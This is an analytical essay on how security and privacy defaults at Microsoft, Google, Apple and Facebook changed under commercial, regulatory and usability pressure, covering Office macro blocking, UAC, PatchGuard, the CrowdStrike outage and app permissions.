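On February 7, 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. In a statement quoted by Thurrott, it acknowledged that under the old design "users could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button."

The block relies on the Mark of the Web, a hidden label that Windows attaches to a file when someone downloads it in a browser or saves it from an email. The label records which zone the file came from. Zone 3 means the internet, for example, and zone 2 means a site that the user or an administrator has marked as trusted.

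Suppose an employee opens an emailed spreadsheet called `invoice.xlsm` in Excel. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the checks Office then makes.

1. Excel finds the Mark of the Web and sees that the file came from zone 3.
2. If the employee has saved the file in a folder designated as a trusted location, Excel runs the macros.
3. If someone on the computer's list of trusted publishers has signed the macros, Excel also runs them.
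4. Otherwise, Excel follows the company's policy on macros, if it has one.
5. If there is no policy but the employee enabled this file's macros before the 2022 change, Excel still trusts the file and runs them.
6. In all other cases, Excel blocks the macros. The warning bar has a "Learn More" button but no button to enable them.

The order of the fourth and fifth checks matters because a user's earlier decision to trust a document could once override an administrator's block. Windows Central's *Microsoft will change how Office handles Trusted Documents to improve security* reported that Microsoft had given the administrator's decision priority.

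The employee can still remove the mark by opening the file's properties in Windows and selecting "Unblock." This takes only a few more clicks than before, but a criminal now has to talk the victim through an unfamiliar procedure outside Office.

### Rollback and resumption

The block reached a preview version of Office on April 12, 2022, and the main version for subscribers in June, according to Office Watch. On July 6, a user asked in the comments on Microsoft's announcement whether the company had withdrawn the block. A Microsoft employee confirmed that a rollback had begun "based on feedback received" and apologized for starting it before telling customers. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reproduces the exchange. Microsoft notified administrators the next day and said on July 11 that the rollback was temporary.

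Ducklin attributed the complaints mainly to organizations that shared documents through cloud services, including Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive. Employees thought of these as internal storage, but Windows could treat files from them as coming from the internet. A spreadsheet downloaded from OneDrive in a browser could carry the mark, while the same spreadsheet copied to the computer by OneDrive's software did not.

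On July 20, Microsoft resumed the change. In its notice, Microsoft (2022) said it had reviewed customers' feedback and improved its instructions for users and administrators, especially for files on SharePoint and shared drives. The notice does not mention any weakening of the block itself. The new version began reaching subscribers on July 27. Many business customers received it in October 2022, and others on a slower update schedule received it in January 2023.

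The rollback is the clearest case of customers weakening an Office default, because Microsoft cited their feedback as the reason. But customers complained that the block had disrupted legitimate work, so compatibility and commercial pressure are hard to separate. Their pressure only briefly delayed the stricter rule, which then took effect, as happened with Internet Explorer's block on old versions of Java in 2014. Microsoft also faced opposing pressure from security specialists, who sharply criticized the rollback, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022).

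### What attackers did next

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that criminals' use of macro attachments in email attacks fell by about 66% from October 2021 through June 2022, while campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Proofpoint counted campaigns, which are groups of related attacks, and included only those its researchers had analyzed.

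A container file, such as an ISO or RAR file, holds other files. Windows marked the downloaded container as coming from the internet, but the document inside did not always get the mark. If the mark was missing, Office showed the old "Enable Content" button. Criminals could also avoid macros by putting a malicious program in the container, or by sending a shortcut that started one when the victim clicked it.

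Proofpoint attributed the shift to Microsoft's announcements. The block itself can explain very little of the fall in macro use, because it had reached only preview users by April and did not arrive in the main version until June, the last month of the study. The Record's headline that macro use plummeted "after default block" is therefore misleading.

Criminals may have changed their methods in advance. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracked began using shortcuts after February 2022, the month of the announcement. More than half of the 15 groups that used ISO files started doing so after January.

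But other causes may explain some of the fall. The figures also include the older XLM macros, for which Microsoft had announced a separate block in October 2021. Neowin's *Microsoft strangely backtracks on decision to block Office macros by default* notes that Microsoft had been restricting them in Excel since January. A single large group could also change the totals. XLM use jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet had stepped up its attacks, and Emotet's activity dropped in April.

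The figures don't show whether people were safer overall. The 66% fall and the 175% rise started from different numbers of campaigns, so they can't be compared directly, and a campaign may reach a handful of people or millions. The block may still have helped by making attacks more expensive. In February, Check Point Research said it hoped some unskilled criminals would give up if they had to pay for a way around the block, but Proofpoint did not test this.

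Microsoft extended the macro block to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024, and later turned off ActiveX controls in Office documents by default. The macro block applies only to Office on Windows, not to the versions for Macs, phones or the web.

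## Windows: kernel access and administrator prompts

A malicious macro can do whatever the person who opened the document can do, so the harm it can cause depends on that person's Windows permissions. For many years, most home users had administrator accounts. Microsoft defines administrative rights as the ability to read and change any part of the operating system, including other users' data.

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among programs. Its code runs in kernel mode, where it can access all of the computer's memory and use every processor instruction. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each can access only its own memory and must go through the kernel for anything else. If a word processor crashes, Windows closes it and keeps running, but if kernel code crashes, Windows halts the whole machine because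 that code may already have damaged something else. Administrators can add code to the kernel by installing drivers, which are programs that operate hardware such as graphics cards.

### Graphics code in Windows NT 4.0

Microsoft built Windows NT for businesses and at first kept most of its graphics code out of the kernel. In version 3.51, a separate user-mode process drew the windows, text and pictures for every program. To draw a line, a program left a request in shared memory, and the processor switched to the graphics process and back. In 1996, with Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft moved the drawing code, the window-management code and the graphics drivers into the kernel.

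Microsoft's *MS Windows NT Kernel-mode User and GDI White Paper* gives speed and memory as the main reasons for moving graphics code into the kernel. On a 100 MHz Pentium, switching to the graphics process took 60 to 70 microseconds, while entering the kernel took only 4 to 5. After the move, PowerPoint displayed information 15 to 20% faster, and a pinball game that had been almost unplayable ran as well as it did on Windows 95. The change also saved up to a megabyte of memory.

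The paper states the commercial reason for wanting this speed. Windows NT 4.0 had the same look as Windows 95, Microsoft's consumer product, and the company expected customers to compare the two. Microsoft did not expect NT to become faster overall, because the new interface would use up much of the gain, but moving the graphics code let it add that interface without slowing NT down.

Microsoft said the move would not affect security because programs still couldn't write to the kernel's memory. It acknowledged that faulty graphics code could now disrupt other parts of the kernel, but said users would notice little difference because Windows NT 3.51 already shut down if the graphics process failed.

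That was a reasonable answer about crashes in the old graphics process, but it did not address attacks. Programs constantly send data to the graphics code, and an attacker who found a flaw in how it handled that data could now gain the kernel's unlimited access. The old process had special privileges too, but it was still a barrier. The move also brought more outside code into the kernel, because hardware manufacturers wrote many of the graphics drivers.

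The technology writer Dave Farquhar, quoted by OSnews, recalls that the move was controversial because people feared a faulty graphics driver could crash the whole system. They were right, and Microsoft later acknowledged in *Windows Vista Display Driver Model* that display drivers in Windows XP, a successor to NT 4.0, could be "a major source of system instability." Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, moved much of the driver code back to user mode.

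### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Microsoft also designed Vista to reduce the use of administrator rights. Windows made the first account on each computer an administrator by default, and about 75% of machines had only that one account. Developers therefore assumed their programs could change anything. In Windows XP, even viewing the time-zone settings required administrator rights.

Vista's answer was User Account Control, or UAC. Suppose someone with an administrator account installs a photo editor.

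1. When the person logs in, Windows creates two tokens, which are records of what a program may do. One carries ordinary rights and the other carries full administrator rights.
2. Windows starts every program with the ordinary token.
3. The photo editor's installer asks for administrator rights so that it can add files to a protected folder.
4. Windows dims the screen and shows a prompt with the installer's name and, if it has a valid signature, its publisher. Other programs can't draw over this prompt to disguise it.
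5. If the person approves, the installer receives the administrator token. The person's other programs keep their ordinary rights.

Microsoft also hoped the prompts would push developers to change their programs. Russinovich explained in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* that the main goal was to let more people work without administrator rights, which required software that did not need those rights. In Anderson's account, a growing platform makes work easy for developers. Windows was already dominant by 2007, so Microsoft could risk making their work harder.

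Microsoft published unusually detailed figures on the results. The table uses data from *User Account Control*, an October 2008 post by Fathi, the vice president in charge of core Windows development. A session is the time from login to logoff, up to 24 hours.

| Measure | Early Vista | Later Vista (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
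| Windows components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts approved by home users with administrator accounts | 89% | 91% |

The number of programs causing prompts fell by 78%, which suggests that many developers rewrote their software. Some of the fall may have happened because people install fewer programs as a computer gets older. Microsoft had been slower to fix its own software, and Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts.

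Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate was close to the one Anthropic later reported for its programming agent, and here too most requests were probably legitimate. A laboratory study gives better evidence of prompt fatigue. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all.

Users also complained. One told Microsoft that Vista seemed to require approval for "every little thing that I do on my PC." Apple mocked the prompts in a television commercial, and Fathi alluded to the commercial in his post.

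### The quieter default in Windows 7

Vista offered few options between prompting for every system change and turning User Account Control (UAC) off. Windows 7, released in 2009, added two settings in between. Microsoft made one of these the default, according to its *User Account Control (UAC)*. Windows would still display a prompt when an outside program requested administrator rights, but no longer when users changed most Windows settings themselves. According to Computerworld, Microsoft expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista.

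To make this work, Windows 7 automatically gave administrator rights to many of the programs that came with it. Microsoft products sold separately did not qualify. Users had long asked for a list where they could exempt other programs they trusted, but Microsoft refused because developers might have their installers add programs to the list instead of fixing them.

Microsoft had tested the new default on people using an early version of Windows 7. DeVaan reported in *Update on UAC* that people became irritated if they saw more than two prompts in a session. About 1 session in 7 had that many prompts under Vista's setting, compared with 1 in 24 under the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how often the two groups' computers picked up malware. This is weak evidence of safety, because criminals had little reason yet to design malware for a default that few people used.

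In January 2009, the blogger Long Zheng showed that a program could turn off UAC under the new default without triggering a prompt. Windows treated the UAC setting like any other setting, so changing it needed no approval. istartedsomething's *Microsoft dismisses Windows 7 UAC security flaw* (2009) reports Microsoft's reply that this behavior was intended and "not a vulnerability."

DeVaan, who ran Windows development, defended that position in February, arguing that malware had to be running on the computer before it could change the setting, and that Windows had other defenses to keep it out. "UAC is not a security boundary," DeVaan wrote, meaning that Microsoft did not promise it would stop malware already running on the machine. Readers answered that they accepted the new default but wanted a prompt if anything tried to change it.

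Microsoft soon gave in and announced in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that changing the UAC level would require approval, much as changing a password requires the old one. The Register's *Windows 7 UAC vuln not a vuln, MS repeats* (2009) mocked the company for fixing what it said was not a flaw.

The fix did not stop malware from misusing the Windows programs that received administrator rights automatically. Russinovich acknowledged this in July, but argued that the new default was no less secure than Vista's because malware could also get around Vista's prompts. For example, it could replace an unsigned installer with a malicious one just before the user approved it. Vista's designers had wanted a true security boundary, but dropped the goal because it would have made Windows harder to use and stopped older programs from working.

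Russinovich was probably right that neither setting would stop determined attackers, but Vista's setting made them trick someone into approving a prompt, and Windows 7 removed that step for some attacks. Microsoft said it made the change because users complained, so usability explains much of it, though those users were also customers whom Apple was trying to win over. Pressure from developers explains little, because their programs still caused prompts.

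### The 2006 dispute over the kernel

Before Vista's release, Microsoft was also in a dispute over Kernel Patch Protection, often called PatchGuard. This feature stopped other software from altering the kernel's code. Criminals altered that code to install rootkits, which hide malware from the rest of the system. Some security companies used similar methods to watch for attacks. eWeek reported that Symantec, for example, intercepted programs' requests to the kernel and checked the data they were sending.

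PatchGuard still let outside companies install drivers in the kernel. It applied only to 64-bit Windows, where Directions on Microsoft (2007) says it had existed since May 2005. A commentator in eWeek wrote that Microsoft left it out of the more common 32-bit versions mainly for the sake of companies such as McAfee, which relied on altering the kernel.

But Microsoft had recently begun selling security software, and its competitors suspected it was using PatchGuard against them. In September 2006, Symantec sent representatives to lobby European Union officials, according to Virus Bulletin's *Vista issues worry vendors* (2006). Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) describes a full-page *Financial Times* advertisement in which McAfee accused Microsoft of shutting it out of vital parts of Vista. The competitors also objected to Windows Security Center, a built-in screen that showed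 whether a computer's protections were working, because it competed with their own screens.

Microsoft replied that it needed PatchGuard to fight rootkits and that its own security products would not alter the kernel either. But Gartner analysts quoted by IT World Canada called the companies' concern legitimate. They noted that PatchGuard did not affect Microsoft's security products because those products lacked the advanced monitoring features that its rivals sold.

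Conover's *Assessment of Windows Vista Kernel-Mode Security* found that Vista's kernel protections dramatically reduced the opportunities for attack, although they had weaknesses. Conover worked for Symantec, which had an incentive to play down the benefit. PatchGuard could therefore have both made Windows safer and hurt Microsoft's competitors, as Anderson and Moore warned that a dominant platform's security rules might.

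The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had fined Microsoft about €500 million in 2004 for using Windows to harm competitors, and it now raised both PatchGuard and Security Center with the company. On October 13, 2006, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, announced a compromise (*Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript*, 2006). Microsoft would keep PatchGuard but create new kernel interfaces, which are official ways for other software to request information or services from the kernel. Security Center would stop sending an alert if a competing product was already sending it. Microsoft made both changes worldwide.

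In CRN's *Microsoft Opening Up Vista Kernel To Security Vendors*, a Gartner analyst called these "acceptable compromises." McAfee and Symantec soon complained that Microsoft had not kept its promise, as CDRinfo reported. Microsoft released a first draft of the kernel interfaces in December and planned to include the final version in Vista's first service pack.

Smith's account is strong evidence that competition law affected the design of Windows. He said the Commission had been "very clear, firm and emphatic" about the changes it wanted. But the Commission's pressure led only to limited, supervised access, because Microsoft kept the ban on altering the kernel. In most of the earlier cases, developers and advertisers wanted looser rules so that they could build on a platform, but Symantec and McAfee were also competing with Microsoft. They treated the stricter rule as a threat to competition,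 much as advertising companies and the British regulator later did with Chrome's plan to block third-party cookies.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its product for detecting attacks. According to Computer Weekly, Falcon should have detected that the file was faulty, but a bug made it crash when it read the file. Because Falcon ran in the kernel as a driver, Windows crashed too.

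The update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). Many of the affected computers belonged to large organizations. Airlines grounded flights, shops could not take card payments, and hospitals canceled operations. Technicians had to repair each machine by hand. They were still doing so four days later, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. The Internet Governance Project (2024) cites an estimate of $5 billion in damage.

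A mistake by one outside company, not an attack, stopped the whole machine. Critics of Windows NT 4.0 had seen the same danger in graphics drivers. According to MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024), a similar update could not have caused the same failure on a Mac, because Apple had begun moving outside software out of the Mac's kernel in 2019.

### Was the European undertaking to blame?

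Microsoft blamed an agreement with the Commission. A spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that Microsoft "cannot legally wall off its operating system in the same way Apple does" (quoted in Brussels Signal, *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage*, 2024). The spokesperson said Microsoft had promised in 2009 to give security companies the same access to Windows that it had itself.

The Commission rejected this. Its spokesperson said that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats within EU competition law, and that it had never raised security concerns about this with the Commission, before or after the failure (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*). In September, the EU's top competition enforcer also denied that competition law had made the outage worse (Crofts and Hirst, 2024).

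The text of the agreement mostly supports the Commission. In its public undertaking of December 16, 2009, Microsoft (2009) promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and make them available to competing products. The undertaking does not mention the kernel. Microsoft (2009) had said that October that it was adding the promise in response to feedback from security companies.

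Microsoft would have broken the agreement if it had moved CrowdStrike and other competitors to interfaces outside the kernel but let its own product, Defender, keep using kernel interfaces closed to them. Moving Defender as well would have kept the agreement, because every product could then have used the same interfaces. it-daily's *How Microsoft is abusing the CrowdStrike outage to its advantage* similarly argues that nothing in the agreement prevented Microsoft from offering security companies an interface outside the kernel.

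Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking as early as December 2019 by giving a year's notice, though it would still have had to obey competition law.

The 2006 dispute is a better defense for Microsoft than the undertaking. PatchGuard applied to Microsoft's own security products too, and the Commission still took up competitors' complaints about it. Microsoft therefore had reason to expect another dispute if it closed the kernel, even if it shut out its own products too. It would also have had to build a replacement for kernel access that was good enough for products that monitored the whole system, and persuade their makers to rewrite them. Competition law probably made closing the kernel slower and riskier for Microsoft, but it did not require CrowdStrike's code to run there.

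The Internet Governance Project, which misdates the Vista changes to 2009, argues that opening the kernel increased the risk of failures but also helped create a market for business security software worth nearly $15 billion a year, in which CrowdStrike has about a 20% share. Customers gained a choice of products and did not have to rely on Microsoft to protect them from flaws in its own software. The comparison is incomplete because interfaces outside the kernel might have supported a competitive market with less risk.

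### Moving security products out of the kernel

Microsoft has been working with security companies on such interfaces since 2025. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. The platform lets security products do more of their work in user mode, where a crash would normally stop only the product, not the whole computer.

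Security products are only beginning to move out of the kernel. Maldonado (2026), in *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus*, reports that Defender, CrowdStrike's Falcon and ESET's security software all have dates for the move. The headline means that Microsoft is closing the kernel to antivirus software, but in its announcement Microsoft refers only to "reducing reliance on kernel-mode components." A product that keeps a driver in the kernel could still crash Windows, though a smaller driver would leave less room for mistakes. Because Defender is moving too, competitors will find it harder to argue that Microsoft is pushing them out of the kernel to gain an advantage.

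## App permissions on phones and on Facebook

Phone makers began with a stricter default than Microsoft's, keeping each app in a sandbox. Android uses the Linux kernel, which can keep people who share a computer out of one another's files. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives each app its own user ID, so the kernel separates apps as it would separate people. On the iPhone, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app has its own randomly assigned home directory and can get other information only through services the operating system provides.

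A permission lets an app use one of these services. Suppose a user lets a messaging app read their contacts so it can show which of their friends already have the app. The operating system supplies the names and numbers. The app can then copy them to its company's servers, where the phone's sandbox has no effect, and the friends are never prompted for their permission.

### Android's list of permissions

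Early versions of Android asked for permission only once, at installation. Google said in its documentation that this was to avoid prompt fatigue. Developers listed the permissions they wanted in a file packaged with the app, and Google's store showed the list on the last page before installation. Users could accept the whole list or cancel. Google did not review apps at the time, so users had to rely heavily on this list.

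In the 2012 paper *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people read and understood the list of permissions. They surveyed 308 Android users online, recruiting them through ads inside apps and giving each a free song. They also met 25 users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones. They hid their interest in security until the end. After each participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

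| Question | Online survey | Coffee-shop study |
|---|---|---|
| Did people look at the permissions? | 17.5% said they had, the last time they installed an app | 4 of 24 did |
| Did they know that the list existed? | No data | 10 of 24 did not |
| Did they understand it? | 8 of 302 answered all three questions correctly | 9 of 25 knew whether an app they used could send text messages |
| Had it ever led them to cancel an installation? | 56.7% said yes | 5 of 25 could give details |

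The survey used a harsh standard, counting an answer as correct only if the person chose every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct option. But in the coffee shop, people did no better than guessing on the question about text messages. Android's headings also misled people. Permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money," and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls.

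Users still grew tired of permission prompts when apps asked only at installation. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings, and three participants said they had stopped reading them. Felt and colleagues hoped that the minority of users who were careful could warn others by writing reviews. They advised against letting users approve permissions one at a time until more users understood them.

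### Looser updates in 2014

Google briefly let users take individual permissions away from an installed app through App Ops, a feature in Android 4.3, but removed it in December 2013. Hiroshi Lockheimer, who ran Android engineering, explained that developers had not built their apps to have functions "turned off behind their backs" (interview quoted in Android Authority, *Android head explains reasoning behind new permission system*, 2015). The digital rights group EFF argued that Google could easily have solved this by giving such apps fake data, such as an empty address book.

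In June 2014, Google made the list of permissions shown when a user installs an Android app shorter and less informative. *Usability versus Privacy instead of Usable Privacy* (Gerber, Volkamer and Renaud) describes how the store sorted the riskier permissions into 13 groups and showed only the groups' names, leaving one group, "Other," off the screen. Users who accepted a group also accepted any permission in it that the app might add later. SecurityWeek's *Android's New App Permissions Setup Raises Red Flags* gives the example of an app with permission to read text messages, which could also send them after an automatic update, without notifying the user. Some text messages cost money, so a dishonest developer could use this to steal from people who had approved something much less risky.

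Google said the groups would help people make informed decisions. Marc Rogers of the security company Lookout thought Google introduced them because apps did not update automatically when they needed a new permission. If he was right, the change helped developers get new versions to their users. It could also help users, because updates fix security flaws, as Jon Oberheide of Duo Security told the news site Threatpost. Oberheide also asked whether a warning that almost everyone ignored was useful. The findings of Felt and colleagues support his doubt, but grouping permissions also took information away from the few people who read the warnings.

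### Android 6 and the exemption for older apps

Android 6, released in late 2015, moved permission prompts to when an app first needed access to something. A user could let a map app see the phone's location but not the contacts. Lake (2015), in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, presented this to developers as an advantage, because people could start using an app without first accepting a list of permissions, and new permissions would no longer hold up updates. The stricter rule also solved the updating problem that Rogers had described.

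But it applied only to apps built for Android 6 or later. Developers declare which version of Android an app is designed for, and an app declared for an older version still received all its permissions at installation, even on a new phone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Android M and Privacy* notes that users could turn off an older app's permissions in the phone's settings. Android then gave the app blank data, much as EFF had suggested. As with two-step sign-in, this protected only people who looked for the setting.

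Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied which developers took advantage of the exemption. They installed 13,599 popular apps on simulated phones and checked monthly from April 2016 to March 2018 which version of Android each app named and which permissions it requested. They counted a permission as essential if more than 75% of similar apps requested it. For example, most navigation apps need the phone's location, but few need its call log.

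Apps that requested more non-essential permissions were slower to move to Android 6, while the number of essential permissions made no difference. The slow apps had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which did not restrict their access to data, so general neglect is a poor explanation for the delay. Once apps moved, they cut their non-essential permissions by about 6% compared with similar apps that had not.

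The 75% rule could misjudge an app with an unusual but legitimate feature. Many developers were also slow to update. *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps* found that 93% of 60,086 free apps targeted an outdated version of Android in December 2015, when Android 6 was only about two months old. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless some developers were delaying to keep their access to data. The version of *Delaying Informed Consent* published in *Management Science* adds that apps with advertising were more likely to delay if they also asked for too many permissions. Delaying reduced their downloads and ratings. According to NYU Stern's *To Upgrade, or Not to Upgrade?*, this was partly because Google's store made such apps less visible. Some developers may not have known about that penalty, so they did not necessarily decide the data was worth the lost downloads.

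Mayya and Viswanathan attribute Google's patience to the variety of Android phones, many of which ran old versions of Android for years. That variety explains why developers had to keep supporting older phones, but not why their apps kept the old treatment on newer ones. Lockheimer's concern about breaking apps explains that better. Blank data kept an older app from crashing, but a video call with a blank picture would still look broken. Google also had a commercial reason to avoid annoying developers, though neither Lockheimer nor Lake mentioned one.

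Spyware makers also exploited the exemption. Cunningham (2019) reported in *Expanding target API level requirements* that more than 95% of the spyware Google detected outside its store was deliberately built for an old version of Android to avoid the prompts.

Google closed the exemption in stages. Cunningham (2017) announced in *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come* that new apps would have to be designed for a recent version of Android from August 2018, and updates to existing apps from November. More than 150,000 apps added the new prompts that year. Apps that never updated could stay as they were until Google announced a limit for them too, starting in November 2022 (Android Developers Blog, 2022). Android 14, released in 2023, blocks the installation of any app designed for a version older than Android 6.

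### The iPhone's stricter default

Apple sandboxed apps and also reviewed each one before it appeared in the App Store. For most of the iPhone's history, ordinary users could not install apps from anywhere else. Since 2024, EU competition rules have required Apple to allow other app stores there, but apps from those stores still run in the sandbox.

Strict rules did not keep developers away. The App Store opened in 2008 with about 500 apps, and Apple counted 1.8 million in 2021. This growth counts against Anderson's argument that a platform competing for developers will weaken its security. But Apple had some unusual advantages. Its customers spent a lot on apps, which made awkward rules worth following. It also opened the store with the sandbox already in place, so it had no old software to break, unlike Microsoft with Windows Vista.

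Until 2012, an iPhone app could read the whole address book without the user's permission. That February, a programmer discovered that the social network Path was copying its users' contacts to its own servers. Members of Congress questioned Apple, which promised to require permission and did so in the next version of its software. Mayya and Viswanathan note that Apple applied the change to all apps at once. Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* now lists contacts, photos, the camera and the microphone among the things apps need permission to access.

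Once a user gave an app permission to read data, the phone did not control what the app did with it. In a 2014 test of 110 popular free Android and iPhone apps, *Who Knows What About Me?* found that 47% of the iPhone apps shared location data with other companies. Someone who let a weather app see their location might also be sharing that location with an advertising company.

In April 2021, Apple sought to limit this kind of sharing by requiring apps to ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, the iPhone withholds its advertising identifier, a number that can be used to track people across apps much as third-party cookies track them across websites. Previously, apps could read the number unless the user had turned it off in the settings. Facebook's owner, Meta, estimated in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion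 in revenue that year.

Apple also sells ads, mostly in the App Store, and critics argued that the prompt helped this business. Apple defines tracking as combining data from different companies, so its own ads, which use data from its own services, do not need the tracking prompt. Apple later added a separate prompt for them. App makers that found it harder to reach customers through Facebook also had more reason to buy ads from Apple. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the prompt. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that Apple's method was neither necessary nor proportionate and especially hurt smaller companies.

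The fine supports the critics' claim about the prompt's effects, but it doesn't show that Apple introduced the prompt to sell ads. Apple earns far more from devices, and it uses privacy to sell them, as Arce's model would predict. Executives at Google and Apple have each defended the approach to privacy that suited their own company's income. In 2019, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that privacy should not be "a luxury good" available only to buyers of premium products. MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Responds to Google's Subtle 'Luxury Good' Dig About Apple Products* (2019) reports that Federighi, Apple's head of software, rejected the apparent criticism and questioned how quickly other companies' business models could change.

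### Friends' data on Facebook

Facebook opened its site to outside developers in 2007. For years, people who installed an app there could give it information about their friends as well as themselves. Suppose Ana installs a personality quiz. A Facebook prompt asks her to let the quiz see her birthday, home town and "likes", and those of her friends. If she approves, Facebook supplies the data, except for friends who have found and changed a setting about apps that other people use. If she has 300 friends, one click could release data about 301 people, and only Ana would have seen the prompt.

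Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected data this way through a quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook did not know exactly what he had collected, but later estimated that the app might have obtained data about as many as 87 million people, or roughly 320 per installer. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook's default had allowed him to collect the data, although its rules prohibited him from passing it on.

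Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving apps this access. New apps lost it immediately, while existing apps had a year to adapt. The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke about four years after the announcement, in March 2018, so it cannot have caused the change.

### What Facebook's documents show

Evidence about Facebook's motives comes from a lawsuit by Six4Three, whose app searched friends' photos for swimsuit pictures. Six4Three sued Facebook after losing access to those photos. In November 2018, a committee of the UK Parliament learned that a Six4Three executive was in London with internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. Columbia Journalism Review recounts that the committee's chair, Damian Collins, sent an official to the executive's hotel to bring him to Parliament. Collins published about 250 pages of the documents on December 5.

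According to PBS's *UK accuses Facebook of giving certain companies preferential access to users' data* (2018), the committee found that Facebook had put companies such as Airbnb and Netflix on "whitelists" that let them keep special access after the 2015 deadline. In Business Insider's *The secret Facebook documents have just been published by British Parliament*, Collins described a recurring idea of "linking access to friends data to the financial value" of a developer's relationship with Facebook. In one September 2013 email, an employee proposed telling certain apps to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook ads to keep their access.

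Facebook also used its control over data access against competitors. Twitter launched a video app called Vine in January 2013, and the same day a Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to users' Facebook friends. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, approved.

In an October 2012 email, Zuckerberg accepted that Facebook leaked information to developers, but said he could not think of a case in which that information had then leaked from one developer to another and caused Facebook a real problem. His reasoning resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. He was also judging the risk by the harm to Facebook, although most of the harm would fall on the people whose data leaked.

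Facebook said the emails were out of context, according to bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove* (2018). The Washington Post's *Facebook allegedly offered advertisers special access to users' data and activities* (2018) reports that Facebook denied giving major advertisers preferential access to data. Facebook said it had discussed several ways to make money from its platform but had never sold anyone's data. It also said that whitelisted companies had generally received only lists of friends, without the friends' private information.

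The objection about context has some merit, because Six4Three gathered the documents to win a lawsuit and may have omitted emails that would help Facebook. The $250,000 email is only a proposal and doesn't prove that any company paid. But Facebook did make the decision about Vine, and it confirmed in explaining the whitelists that some companies kept access that others lost. The documents are therefore good evidence that Facebook treated access to friends' data as a commercial asset, but weaker evidence that it exchanged the data for advertising money.

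They also suggest that the stricter rule of 2014 served Facebook's commercial interests, as Anderson and Moore would expect of a dominant platform. Facebook had over a billion users by then and depended less on small developers. Restricting access to friends' data protected users, but it also let Facebook choose which companies kept that access.

### The two FTC orders

Years before the scandal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of deceiving its users. One complaint was that even when people limited a post to their friends, apps that those friends used could still read it. Facebook settled. The final order, issued in 2012, forbade it to misrepresent its privacy settings and required it to run a privacy program and submit to outside audits every two years for 20 years. The order carried no fine and did not forbid Facebook to share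 friends' data with apps.

In July 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order, partly through the same practice. The FTC also alleged that when developers broke Facebook's rules, Facebook's response often depended on whether it was making money from them. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to more oversight, including a privacy committee on its board. The penalty was by far the largest the FTC had imposed over privacy, but it equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it left the company's financial incentives unchanged.

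### What forced each company to change

| | Android | iPhone | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's main income | Advertising | Devices and services | Advertising |
| People most exposed | Users who accepted permissions unread, and their contacts | Users whose apps passed data on, and their contacts | Friends of people who installed an app |
| Time allowed for existing apps | About three years | None in 2012 | One year, and longer for some companies |
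| Main pressure for stricter rules | Privacy criticism and the problem of blocked updates | A scandal and Congress in 2012, then Apple's own strategy in 2021 | Facebook's own strategy in 2014, then the FTC |

The companies' sources of income fit the differences fairly well. Apple could restrict advertisers without losing much income. Google and Facebook had more reason to tolerate apps that collected data, because advertising funded both the companies and many of those apps. Kummer and Schulte (2019), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, found that developers of Android apps charged lower prices in return for more access to personal information. A stricter default could therefore have meant fewer free apps, which would have mattered to people who bought cheap Android phones.

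But income does not explain everything, because Google eventually imposed permission prompts on nearly all apps while still depending on advertising. It could make the change gradually, and it had ways of learning about Android users that did not depend on app permissions. The evidence of commercial motives is also stronger for Facebook, where it includes emails among executives. For Android, the evidence is mainly who benefited, and Google's concern about breaking older apps is a reasonable alternative explanation.

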